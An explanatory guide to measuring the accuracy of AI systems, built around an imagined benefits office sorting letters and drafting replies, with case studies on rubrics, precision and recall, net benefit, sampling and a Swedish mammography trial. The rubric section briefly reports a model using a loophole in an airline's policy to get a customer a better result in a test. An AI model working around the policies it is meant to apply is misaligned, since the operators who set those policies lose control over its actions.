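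The tool also made a different kind of mistake, valuing around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone can prove this mistake because the correct values are in public databases, and Lavingia said VA staff later fixed the errors. Nobody could fix the "munchable" labels in the same way, because the term had no agreed definition. ProPublica could point to labels that looked absurd, but nobody could calculate an error rate. ProPublica found that the instructions improved in response to past errors only where the model had flagged too few contracts.

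The VA said its staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any, and Lavingia said no contract was cancelled without human review. He also said he would never recommend simply following his code's output. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, though this doesn't show that the tool was the reason. Still, the reviewers received a list sorted by a label that had no clear definition. If two VA contracting officers had labelled 50 contracts by hand from the same instructions, they would probably have disagreed about how to label support services.

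Professional researchers leave terms undefined too. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 tasks in which papers from eight leading journals used a language model to measure a social concept. In 29 of them, the researchers named the concept with a word or short phrase and did not define it. In one prompt, they asked only whether a post was "offensive". The papers reported no validation for 8 of the tasks.

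A good definition doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Desai and colleagues cite research in which detailed definitions in the instructions sometimes made a model perform worse. When the clerks agree, it shows that people can do the task from the written definition, but the office still has to test whether the system can.

### Criteria drift

Sorting letters has a short list of possible answers. Drafting has no such list, and people often can't say what they want from a draft until they have seen one they dislike. They need criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs changes their criteria, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls *criteria drift*.

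In one study, nine professionals who build products with language models tried out a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. Most used it on a model's attempts to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, giving the outputs a thumbs up or down. Some participants added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any output with an item that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Several realised that they needed to change earlier grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, just to be consistent.

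Adding a criterion usually means someone has learned something about the job. Loosening one is riskier, because a team that does so whenever the model falls short is fitting the standard to the model's performance. The benefits office could check a looser criterion by asking whether it would accept the same work from a new clerk.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria before judging outputs. They studied nine people, who each spent up to 40 minutes on an exercise that wasn't their own work. The study shows that criteria can drift, but not how much drift to expect in an office that has answered letters for decades. Still, the finding partly conflicts with the advice to fix a criterion before seeing the results.

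The office can do both if it uses two batches. The clerks read the first, perhaps 30 replies, only to work out their standard. One of Shankar's participants said the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first. The clerks then write the standard down, date it, and apply it to a second batch that none of them has seen. If they change the standard later, they have to mark the old replies again, or scores from different months won't be comparable. The first batch can be mostly past replies by clerks, so this work can begin before the office has a system. But it should eventually include some machine drafts, because models make mistakes that clerks don't.

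### Turning "a good reply" into a rubric

A *rubric* replaces one broad question, such as "Is this a good reply?", with several narrow ones that a marker can answer with yes or no. A rubric for the office's drafts might look like this.

| Item | Must pass? |
|---|---|
| Does the reply answer every question in the letter? | Yes |
| Do all dates and amounts match the claimant's record? | Yes |
| Can the marker point to a rule that supports each statement about entitlement? | Yes |
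| Does the reply acknowledge any change that the letter reports? | Yes |
| Does it say what happens next, and by when? | No |
| Does it explain every term on the office's list of jargon? | No |
| If the letter mentions a death or illness, does the reply acknowledge it? | No |

The right-hand column follows a suggestion from one of Shankar's participants, who wanted to separate criteria that a reply must "absolutely pass" from those where some failure is acceptable. The office might require a reply to pass the first four items and any two of the others.

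Whether two people can apply an item the same way depends on its wording. Anthropic's sample rubric for a refund request includes the item "Agent showed empathy for customer's frustration", on which reasonable markers could disagree. The last item in the office's rubric requires something both clerks can point to, but it measures less, since a stock phrase about being sorry for someone's loss would pass. The clerks should test each item separately, as they did the flags, and rewrite the ones they can't agree on. Software can check a few items, such as a word limit, better than people can. The office would have to test whether an AI grader can apply the rest.

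A reply can pass every item and still be poor. It might answer three questions in a confusing order, or bury the one sentence the claimant needs under four paragraphs of accurate background. A rubric can also fail a good output. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. This gave the customer a better result, but the test as written counted it as a failure. (A benefits office has to treat people equally, so it might well agree with the test.)

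To help with both problems, clerks can also be asked, as an unscored question, whether they would sign the reply as it stands. If a clerk wouldn't sign a draft that passed, or would sign one that failed, the rubric is probably missing an item or contains a bad one.

### Agreement without validity

Agreement between two markers shows *reliability*, meaning that different people get the same result, but not *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality it is meant to measure. Two clerks could agree perfectly on whether a reply contains the word "sorry" without learning much about whether it was kind.

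Benchmark designers often neglect this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since the average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.52 for the 46 papers that two reviewers assessed.

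Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite quality separately and keeping unrelated demands out of the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a specific output format, which can itself be difficult for a model. The letter task has the same problem, because the system must return a verdict and quote the sentence that supports it. If it gives the right verdict but paraphrases the sentence, the office should record a formatting error, not a missed change.

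A system can also reach the right label for the wrong reason. In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pita (2026) argues that a model may agree with human coders because it relies on a surface feature that usually accompanies what they are looking for. Human coders can rely on such features too. In a speed-dating study Pita discusses, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. The two sets of ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the human raters treated negative words as a sign of rejection, though in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

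Shortcuts can also harm some people more than others. Pita describes research in which language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the nineteen codes, the errors varied with characteristics of the people interviewed. For one code, low educational ambition, they were uneven enough to create a difference between groups that did not exist in the interviews. The researchers didn't establish why the errors varied this way. A single agreement figure would have hidden the pattern. The benefits office could check for a similar pattern by comparing error rates across groups of claimants.

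In the letter task, a model might take a shortcut and flag any letter that contains "moved" or "new job". To detect this, the office can write letters for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. "Would I lose money if I moved?" contains "moved" but reports no change, while "I'm on nights at the bakery now" may well report a change without using either phrase. In an older experiment that Pita cites, researchers tested language models on sentence pairs chosen so that the usual shortcut gave the wrong answer. The models scored below 10%, where guessing would have given 50%. Today's models are far stronger, but this kind of test still works.

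Pita's own remedy, "grain calibration", is to split the concept into parts, have the model quote evidence for each, and combine the results by a stated rule. For the letters, the parts might be whether the writer describes a fact about their work, home or household, whether that fact is new, and whether it is already true. A letter would count as reporting a change only if it met all three conditions. This makes mistakes much easier to locate, although a quoted sentence doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

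An office that only needs the right answers can reasonably ignore how the system gets them, as long as the incoming letters resemble the ones in the test. A shortcut becomes a problem when the letters start to differ, for instance after the office redesigns a form and claimants start describing changes in different words.

### Reference answers in a hospital

Expert labels can fall short even when the experts are excellent. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital, watching managers evaluate five AI tools. ("Ground truth" is the usual machine-learning term for reference answers.) All five tools had impressive published results, mostly reported as AUC, a summary of error rates in which 1.0 is perfect. A tool that estimated the age of children's bones from X-rays scored 0.989, and one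 that looked for breast cancer in mammograms had reportedly beaten radiologists.

The managers, most of them practising radiologists, tried the tools on the hospital's own cases, and none of the tools met expectations. One was supposed to outline brain tumours, but a manager complained that it included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

When the managers looked for explanations, they began to question the reference answers. The experts who supplied labels for the mammogram tool had looked only at the current image, so that people and software would have the same information. A radiologist who did that with a real patient would be committing malpractice, because comparing new images with old ones is a basic part of the job. The labels captured what Lebovitz and colleagues call "know-what", the answer an expert writes down, but not "know-how", the way the expert works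 towards an answer when the evidence is unclear.

The hospital's own test had a similar flaw. For bone age, the managers used the average of two senior radiologists' opinions as the reference answer, then realised they didn't know how often radiologists agreed with one another, or with themselves. So the disappointing pilots don't prove that the tools were wrong, because in some cases the hospital may have compared one uncertain opinion with another.

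The managers took three of the five tools further, mostly for reasons other than accuracy figures. For brain tumours and bone age, the existing methods were so inconsistent that a flawed tool might still help. One manager said of measuring tumours that "almost anything would be an improvement". A third tool moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, and the managers tolerated its errors because a radiologist would still read every image. They were less sure about the two breast cancer tools. Biopsies and long-term follow-up provided better reference answers for these tools but were expensive to collect, and the tools' benefit remained unclear.

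This was one hospital in 2019, with image classifiers that are now old, but an office that relies on its clerks' opinions faces the same difficulty. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), by the same researchers, advises managers to find out what a tool's ground truth is before they adopt it. The benefits office can get something like a biopsy result by taking letters from a year ago and looking up what later happened to each claim. If both clerks marked a letter "no change" and the claimant was then overpaid for months, the clerks agreed on the wrong answer.

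### When agreement stays low

Some tasks will still divide competent people after two or three rounds of rewriting. The office then has three reasonable options.

The office can narrow the task. Suppose the clerks agree on nearly all letters about jobs and addresses but keep disagreeing about who counts as living in a household. The system could flag only jobs and addresses and leave household letters to a clerk. Narrowing the task this way would save less time, and the office would have to test whether the system recognises household letters.

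Splitting the task lets the system do more of the work. The system could answer the factual question of whether a letter mentions anyone joining or leaving the household, and a clerk could decide whether that counts as a change. Two people are much more likely to agree on the factual question, so the office can measure the system's accuracy on it and leave the rest to the clerk's judgement.

The last option is to offer the tool as a drafting aid and make no claim about its accuracy. A clerk reads the letter, takes what is useful from the draft and signs the result. The office can still measure how long this takes and how much the clerks rewrite, but it shouldn't advertise a percentage of correct drafts or let any go out unread. This suits replies, where several quite different drafts may be equally good, but not the flags, because nobody checks the unflagged letters for changes.

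## Choosing measures of correct output

Once clerks can agree on the right answers, the office can count how often the system gives them. A yes-or-no task has four possible outcomes. The system can flag a letter that reports a change (a *true positive*) or one that doesn't (a *false positive*, or false alarm). If it doesn't flag a letter, it has either missed a change (a *false negative*) or correctly ignored a letter that reports none (a *true negative*). An invented month at the benefits office might look like this.

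| | Reports a change | No change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all outputs that are right. Here it is (450 + 9,025) / 10,000, or 94.75%. A program that answered "no change" to every letter would score slightly higher, at 95%, because it would get 9,500 of them right. Google gives a similar example in a guide to these measures and advises against relying on accuracy when one answer is much rarer than the other.

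*Recall* is the number of cases the system correctly flagged divided by the number it should have flagged, here 450 out of 500, or 90%. *Precision* is the number it correctly flagged divided by the total number it flagged, here 450 out of 925, or about 49%. The program that always answers "no change" has a recall of zero, so measuring recall makes its failure obvious.

### Rare cases and false alarms

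Half the flags are wrong, even though the system wrongly flags only 5% of the letters without a change, because there are 19 of those letters for every letter that reports one. Clerks who judge the system by its precision may therefore think it is worse than it is. On a test set in which half the letters reported a change, the same system would have a precision of about 95%. If only 1% did, its precision would be about 15%. A supplier's precision figure means little unless the supplier also states how common the true cases were in its test.

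The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a system with figures like these. It processes around 2 million online messages from benefit claimants a month and flags those that may indicate a risk of harm. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record from October 2025, gives a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% for 2024, and notes that low precision is expected for such a rare outcome. The system raises between five and six false alarms for every message it rightly flags. This may well be acceptable, because a case manager needs only a quick look to check a false alarm, and staff still read the unflagged messages in the normal way.

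The recall figure is less certain than it looks. Staff created the reference answers by flagging only messages that contained particular keywords, so some urgent messages without those words are probably labeled non-urgent. If the system also misses those messages, its recall score doesn't count the errors.

DWP also sorts about 25,000 scanned letters a day by theme, including "change of address", a task very close to the benefits office's. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* lists precision, recall and F1 as DWP's measures but gives no values for them, so readers can't tell how many changes of address the system misses. Developers tested the system on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters, and staff then reviewed its live outputs daily.

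### Letting the cost of errors set the criterion

The office can't tell from recall and precision how many false alarms to accept to find one more change. It also has to estimate the staff time each error takes. Suppose a clerk needs 4 minutes to check a flag and record the result, a minute more than the specification allowed, and 120 minutes to repair a missed change. Clerks then spend 925 × 4 + 50 × 120 = 9,700 minutes a month on checks and repairs. The table compares this system with three alternatives, using invented figures.

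| | Found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office's system | 450 | 475 | 94.75% | 49% | 90% | 9,700 |
| A more cautious system | 300 | 50 | 97.5% | 86% | 60% | 25,400 |
| Flag every letter | 500 | 9,500 | 5% | 5% | 100% | 40,000 |
| Always "no change" | 0 | 0 | 95% | none | 0% | 60,000 |

An office that chose by accuracy would buy the cautious system and spend more than two and a half times as many minutes as with the other system. It would make the same mistake if it chose by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because the cautious system scores 0.71 and the other 0.63. Google's guide recommends F1 over accuracy when one answer is rare. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, warn against using either measure. Of the 32 measures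 they reviewed, only F1 failed both of their tests, partly because it ignores true negatives and doesn't properly account for how serious each error is.

These times also determine when the system should flag a letter. A check takes 4 minutes and a missed change takes 120, so a check is worthwhile whenever the chance that a letter reports a change is above 4/120, or about 3.3%. The system should flag a letter with a 5% chance of reporting a change, even though it probably doesn't report one. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument about medicine, where an unlikely disease can still be a high risk if missing it would be harmful enough.

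This only works if the system's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 3% of the letters it scores at 3% report a change. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data from 894 women included 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. If a model's estimates are too low, some cases that belong above the threshold will fall below it.

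Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for this model, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds between 5% and 40%, so experts disagree considerably about how harmful the errors are. At the 10% threshold, the model caught 414 of 434 malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called *net benefit*, which subtracts false positives from true positives after scaling them by their relative cost:

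net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of cases and t is the threshold. At the office's threshold of 3.3%, 29 false alarms cancel out one found change. The system's 450 found changes and 475 false alarms are equivalent to finding about 434 changes with no false alarms, a net benefit of 0.043. Flagging every letter is equivalent to finding about 172 changes, and flagging none is equivalent to finding zero. A system isn't worth using unless it beats both of these policies, even if its other scores are good.

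In the same paper, Van Calster and colleagues criticise criteria like the office's "at least 98% of changes". They argue that a minimum recall has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold needed to reach it can vary widely with how common the cases are. The office can test its criterion by comparing the time saved on repairs with the time spent checking flags. Raising recall from 90% to 98% would find 40 more changes and save 4,800 minutes of repairs, which is the time needed to check 1,200 more flags. If reaching 98% takes 3,000 more flags, the criterion is too strict, at least when the office counts only staff time.

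Another useful measure is the share of unflagged letters that do report a change. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses this *false omission rate* as its measure of risk. For the office it is 50 out of 9,075, or 0.55%. The office can estimate it from the clerk's sample of unflagged letters. However, a low rate can be falsely reassuring, because always answering "no change" would give a rate of only 5%.

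### Extraction and summaries

When a system extracts several facts from a document, the office should mark each field separately. It should also count wrong values, missed values and values that weren't in the document as different errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, a 2024 study, had ChatGPT extract the results of two dementia tests from medical notes. Recall was about 90% for both tests. Precision was 82.7% for the more common test but only 57.5% for the rarer one, because ChatGPT sometimes supplied a result that wasn't in the notes. Yet overall accuracy was higher for the rarer test, at 89% compared with 83% for the common one.

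A summary has no fixed list of fields, so markers have to create one. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* used a language model to split each nursing note into single claims and check each against a transcript. The paper reported both the average share of supported claims and the share of notes with any unsupported claim. These two figures can differ greatly. If 1.5% of sentences are unsupported and the errors fall at random, about a quarter of 20-sentence summaries contain at least one error.

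This method finds only what the summary added, so a summary that left out half the letter could still score 100%. To find omissions, someone has to list the points the summary should contain and check for each one. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes what was then the largest manual evaluation of AI-written clinical notes, in which Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences. They found omissions at a rate of 3.45%, compared with 1.47% for invented content.

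### Grading errors by severity

Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the invented content to be significant, meaning that it could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Few researchers assess how serious errors are. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the harm that errors might do.

Errors in simple matching tasks also differ in severity. DWP has a tool that matches the medical conditions claimants describe to an official list. An early version compared spellings and matched "chronic fatigue" to "chronic renal failure". DWP slides on UKAuthority's site include other errors, such as "high blood pressure" matched to "high cholesterol" and "complex PTSD" to "coma". Each counts as one error in an accuracy figure, but a clerk who trusted the match to "coma" would badly misunderstand the claimant's condition.

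For its draft replies, the benefits office could use three grades.

| Grade | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Nobody acts differently | A misspelt street name in the body of the reply |
| Moderate | Someone has to write or call again | One of two questions goes unanswered |
| Serious | Someone may lose money or a legal right | The reply gives the wrong deadline for an appeal |

The office should set a separate limit for each grade. If the grades were combined into one score, correcting many street names could offset several wrong deadlines in a new version. Two clerks should also grade some of the errors independently, since they may agree that a statement is wrong but disagree about how much harm it could do. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers marked inaccuracies, inventions and omissions in summaries by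 older models and judged the potential for harm separately. On average, they rated the potential harm from individual errors as low.

### Whether an agent finished the job

An AI agent carries out many steps itself. It might read a letter to the benefits office, find the claimant's record, change the address, recalculate the payment and send a reply. The main measure should be the share of letters for which it completed the whole job, making every required change and altering nothing else. Scoring each step separately would give 80% to an agent that chose the wrong person's record but did the other four steps correctly, even though it had made things worse.

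Counting an agent's intermediate mistakes helps developers find faults, but the count may not reflect how often those mistakes affect the final result. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested medical agents on simulated cases and counted the patient statements and measurements that they made up. The original agent made something up in 97% of cases, and an improved version did so in 96%. But a filter blocked many of these inventions, and the share of cases in which the remaining ones affected the diagnosis fell from 70% to 36%.

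### When the system declines to answer

A system can avoid some errors by passing hard cases to a person. This is called *abstention*, and the share of cases the system answers is its *coverage*. The office should report coverage alongside accuracy, as it should for letters that the specification excludes.

Suppose the office's system declines the 1,000 letters it is least sure about, which include 100 of the 500 changes (invented figures again). Among the other 9,000 letters, it finds 380 changes, misses 20 and raises 180 false alarms. On the letters it answers, accuracy rises from 94.75% to 97.8%, recall from 90% to 95%, and precision from 49% to 68%. But the system itself now finds only 380 of the 500 changes, or 76%, and the clerks have to sort the 1,000 letters it declined.

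The office can calculate whether having the system decline some letters saves time. Checking the flags takes 2,240 minutes a month and repairing the 20 misses takes 2,400. Sorting the declined letters at 3 minutes each takes 3,000, and if the clerks miss 4 of the 100 changes in them, repairs take another 480. The total is 8,120 minutes, which is 1,580 fewer than if the system answered every letter. The saving would disappear if the system declined many more letters that it would have handled correctly.

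A marker should therefore judge whether the system was right to decline. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, a chatbot played a patient from a script, and two reviewers recorded whether it declined each question and whether that was appropriate because the script didn't contain the answer. Organisations that deploy such systems don't always publish these figures. DWP uses software to read addresses and reference numbers from about 5,000 returned letters a month, and a person takes over if the software can't extract the address. DWP's *CMG Return Letters processing* doesn't state how often this happens and gives the model's performance as "N/A".

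### Cost per correct output

A cheap system that is often wrong can cost more than an expensive one that is usually right. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds:

cost per correct output = cost per attempt / success rate

If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds half the time, a correct answer takes two attempts on average and costs 4 cents. If the system never succeeds, the cost per correct answer is infinite.

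The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that recognising a correct answer costs nothing. Neither is likely to be true in an office. A system that fails on a letter because of the handwriting will probably fail again on the second attempt, and somebody has to read each draft to check it. Including the cost of checking can change which of two systems is cheaper. Suppose system A costs 2 cents a draft and gets 60% right, while system B costs 10 cents and gets 90% right. Counting only model costs, a correct draft costs 3 cents from A and 11 cents from B. If a clerk also spends $2 of working time checking each draft, a correct draft costs $3.37 from A and $2.33 from B.

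The measure can still mislead if it leaves out the harm from wrong outputs. If the office counts only the time spent checking flags, its system takes 8.2 minutes for each change it finds (3,700 / 450), while the cautious system takes 4.7 (1,400 / 300). The cautious system looks better by this measure, although it misses 200 changes. Including repairs raises the figures to about 22 minutes for the office's system and 85 for the cautious one.

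### Comparing the system with people

Even qualified experts make errors at work. Erol and colleagues treat an expert as nearly always right, so that a correct human answer costs only the expert's wages, which is a convenient simplification for exam questions. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study, physicians' own notes averaged 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and 4.16 for completeness. The AI-written notes scored lower, at 4.52 and 4.00, but the physicians' notes would also have failed a criterion of perfect completeness.

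The benefits office's clerks find 96% of changes. Sorting 10,000 letters takes them 30,000 minutes a month, and repairing their 20 misses takes another 2,400. Even without their false alarms, that total is more than three times the system's 9,700 minutes. But the system misses 50 changes. The two totals would be equal only if each miss took about 880 minutes, or nearly 15 hours, to repair instead of two hours.

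So the choice depends on how much harm the office thinks a miss does to the claimant, which is not included in the 120 minutes of staff time. The harm to someone who spends four months on the wrong payment and then has to repay it may well outweigh 15 hours of a clerk's work. The office could estimate that harm in figures. It could also require the system to miss no more changes than the clerks do, so that saving staff time does not mean more errors for claimants. Van Calster and colleagues reject this kind of minimum recall, but it is defensible as a promise to claimants. It also fits the approach in Google's planning guide, where a team optimises one measure while keeping another above a set level.

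The office's choice of baseline matters. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* reports that the old spelling-based tool matched 35% of conditions correctly, while the language model that replaced it matched 87% of 360 test cases, with a later monthly average of 91.4%. This is a large improvement, but the record has no accuracy figure for staff who match conditions by hand, so it can't show whether the new tool is as good as they are.

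### When the average is not enough

An overall figure can meet the criterion while one group bears most of the errors. Suppose 400 of the office's 500 changes arrive in typed letters and 100 in handwritten ones. The system finds 380 of the typed changes (95%) and 70 of the handwritten ones (70%). Overall recall is 90%, but 30 of the 50 missed changes come from people who write by hand, who send only a fifth of all changes. If those people are mostly older, the system works worse for older people.

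DWP's record on urgent messages lists non-standard spelling as a similar risk. *Unreliable AI usage by DWP* (2025), from the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, alleges that the department's algorithms have already shown bias by age, disability and nationality. DWP answers the concern about bias in the medical matching tool partly by noting that the model never receives a claimant's name, address or gender. The model therefore can't use those details directly, but its errors may still fall unevenly, because people from different groups may describe the same illness in different words. DWP would have to compare error rates between groups to find out.

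The office can set a minimum for each group as well as an overall one, though the figure for handwritten changes will be much less certain because there are only 100 a month. For a few kinds of serious case, a minimum percentage may not be enough. If a woman writes that she has left a violent partner and the system misses her new address, the office's next letter could go to his house. The office could collect examples of such letters and reject any version of the system that gets one wrong, or send every letter that mentions violence to a clerk.

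### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers in Sweden used several of these measures together in a large trial of AI in breast cancer screening. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to turn the marks on only after reading the image themselves.

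The task, deciding whether to call a woman back for more tests, is narrow. The reference answers are also unusually good, because they came from pathology reports on tissue samples. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025) reported detection, false alarms and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) then added the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last screening. These *interval cancers* are the closest thing to a count of the cancers that screening missed.

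| Measure | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of women called back who had cancer (precision) | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (recall, or sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

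Accuracy would have been a useless measure here, because a clinic that never called anyone back would have been right for 99.2% of women, compared with 98.4% for the AI-supported group.

The main criterion, set before the results were in, was that the rate of interval cancers with AI could be at most 20% higher than with two radiologists. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed. The trial shows that the method was not much worse on this measure, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. It doesn't establish that AI lowered the rate, because the difference was not statistically significant, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on the journal's press material, presents the 12% as a reduction that the AI achieved.

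The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within the two years. Doctors may have caught some of them usefully early, but others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance, since the extra invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the least aggressive early-stage type did not increase. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

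The averages also hide differences between groups. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without for women with extremely dense breasts. Even with AI, screening missed a larger share of these women's cancers than average. Nobody can make the same comparison by ethnicity because the researchers did not record it.

The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, compares it with two other prospective studies that found smaller gains. In a Korean study, where a single radiologist read each image with AI support, detection rose by about 14%. In the other study, where AI replaced one of two radiologists, detection rose by 4%, but the evidence showed only that it had not become much worse. The reviewers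 advise against averaging the three results because the studies tested different ways of using AI.

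## Measuring accuracy on a sample

The Swedish researchers followed more than 100,000 women and still couldn't establish whether AI had lowered the rate of interval cancers. An office that tests a system on a few hundred letters will learn much less. Before it relies on the result, it needs to know how far off the figure could be. That depends on how it chose the letters, how many there were and who marked the answers. (All figures for the benefits office are again invented.)

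### When a supplier's figure doesn't hold

Epic, a company that sells patient-record software to US hospitals, supplied a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the model's AUC was 0.63 on 38,455 stays at their hospital.

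At the alert level studied, the model raised an alert for 6,971 hospital stays. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its recall was 33% and its precision 12%. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it caught, so an alert could have changed the treatment of very few people.

Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. Even if so, a hospital could only have found out how much tuning it needed by testing the model on its own patients. According to the health news site STAT, Epic revised the model in 2022, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

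Published scores for language models can mislead a buyer in a similar way. In November 2026, Epoch AI graded models by hand on its own work. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

A different set of tasks can reverse the ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they rated it poorly at software engineering. They left out government because they wanted the fields where the strongest models matter most, so neither ranking is much help to a benefits office. The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) makes the same point about a well-known set of very hard questions, 41% of them mathematics, and advises readers to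 devise tests from the work they need done.

### Drawing the letters

A test set can represent the office's letters only if every letter had a known chance of being picked. The simplest method is to number a whole year's letters and have a computer pick some at random. Last week's letters alone may include nothing about, for example, the yearly change in payment rates. Picking letters by hand is riskier, because staff remember the strange ones and a supplier will prefer the ones that work in a demonstration.

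Researchers often use whatever data is easiest to get, which is known as *convenience sampling*. In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% relied on it entirely and another 27% in part, while only 17.1% used any random sampling. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

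A random sample contains few rare cases. Among 400 random letters, only about 20 will report a change, so the office would have to label 4,000 to get 200 changes. It can label far fewer if it oversamples letters that are likely to report a change and then corrects for the oversampling.

Suppose the clerks sent 600 letters to the changes team and 9,400 to general enquiries last month. The office draws 300 letters at random from the first pile and 470 from the second, and mixes them so that nobody can tell where each one went. Two clerks then label all 770 from scratch, which takes about 77 hours in total.

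| Where clerks had sent the letter | Letters in the month | Letters tested | Each stands for | Changes in the test | Found by the system | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes team | 600 | 300 | 2 letters | 240 | 220 | 6 |
| General enquiries | 9,400 | 470 | 20 letters | 1 | 0 | 23 |

If the office adds up the results for the 770 letters, recall is 91% (220 of 241 changes) and precision is 88% (220 of 249 flags). Neither figure is right for the month as a whole. When the office multiplies each count by the number of letters each tested letter stands for, recall is 88% (440 of 500 changes) and precision is 48% (440 of 912 flags). Precision falls so far because most of the false alarms came from the general enquiries pile, where each tested letter stands for 20.

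If the system had found the one change in the general enquiries pile, weighted recall would have been 92% instead of 88%. Because a single letter affects the result this much, the office should sample more letters from that pile, even though labelling them is tedious. It can't leave the pile out, because the pile contains the changes that clerks missed, and a test using only the changes they caught wouldn't show whether the system catches the others.

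Skipping the correction can distort research results too. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images to check a language model that grades outputs. The researchers drew equal numbers of images from each score the model had given, so that rare scores were well represented. Without reweighting, their estimate of the model's bias for one group of images would have been off by more than 0.38, a large error given that the four people's average labels ranged from 0.82 to 1.26.

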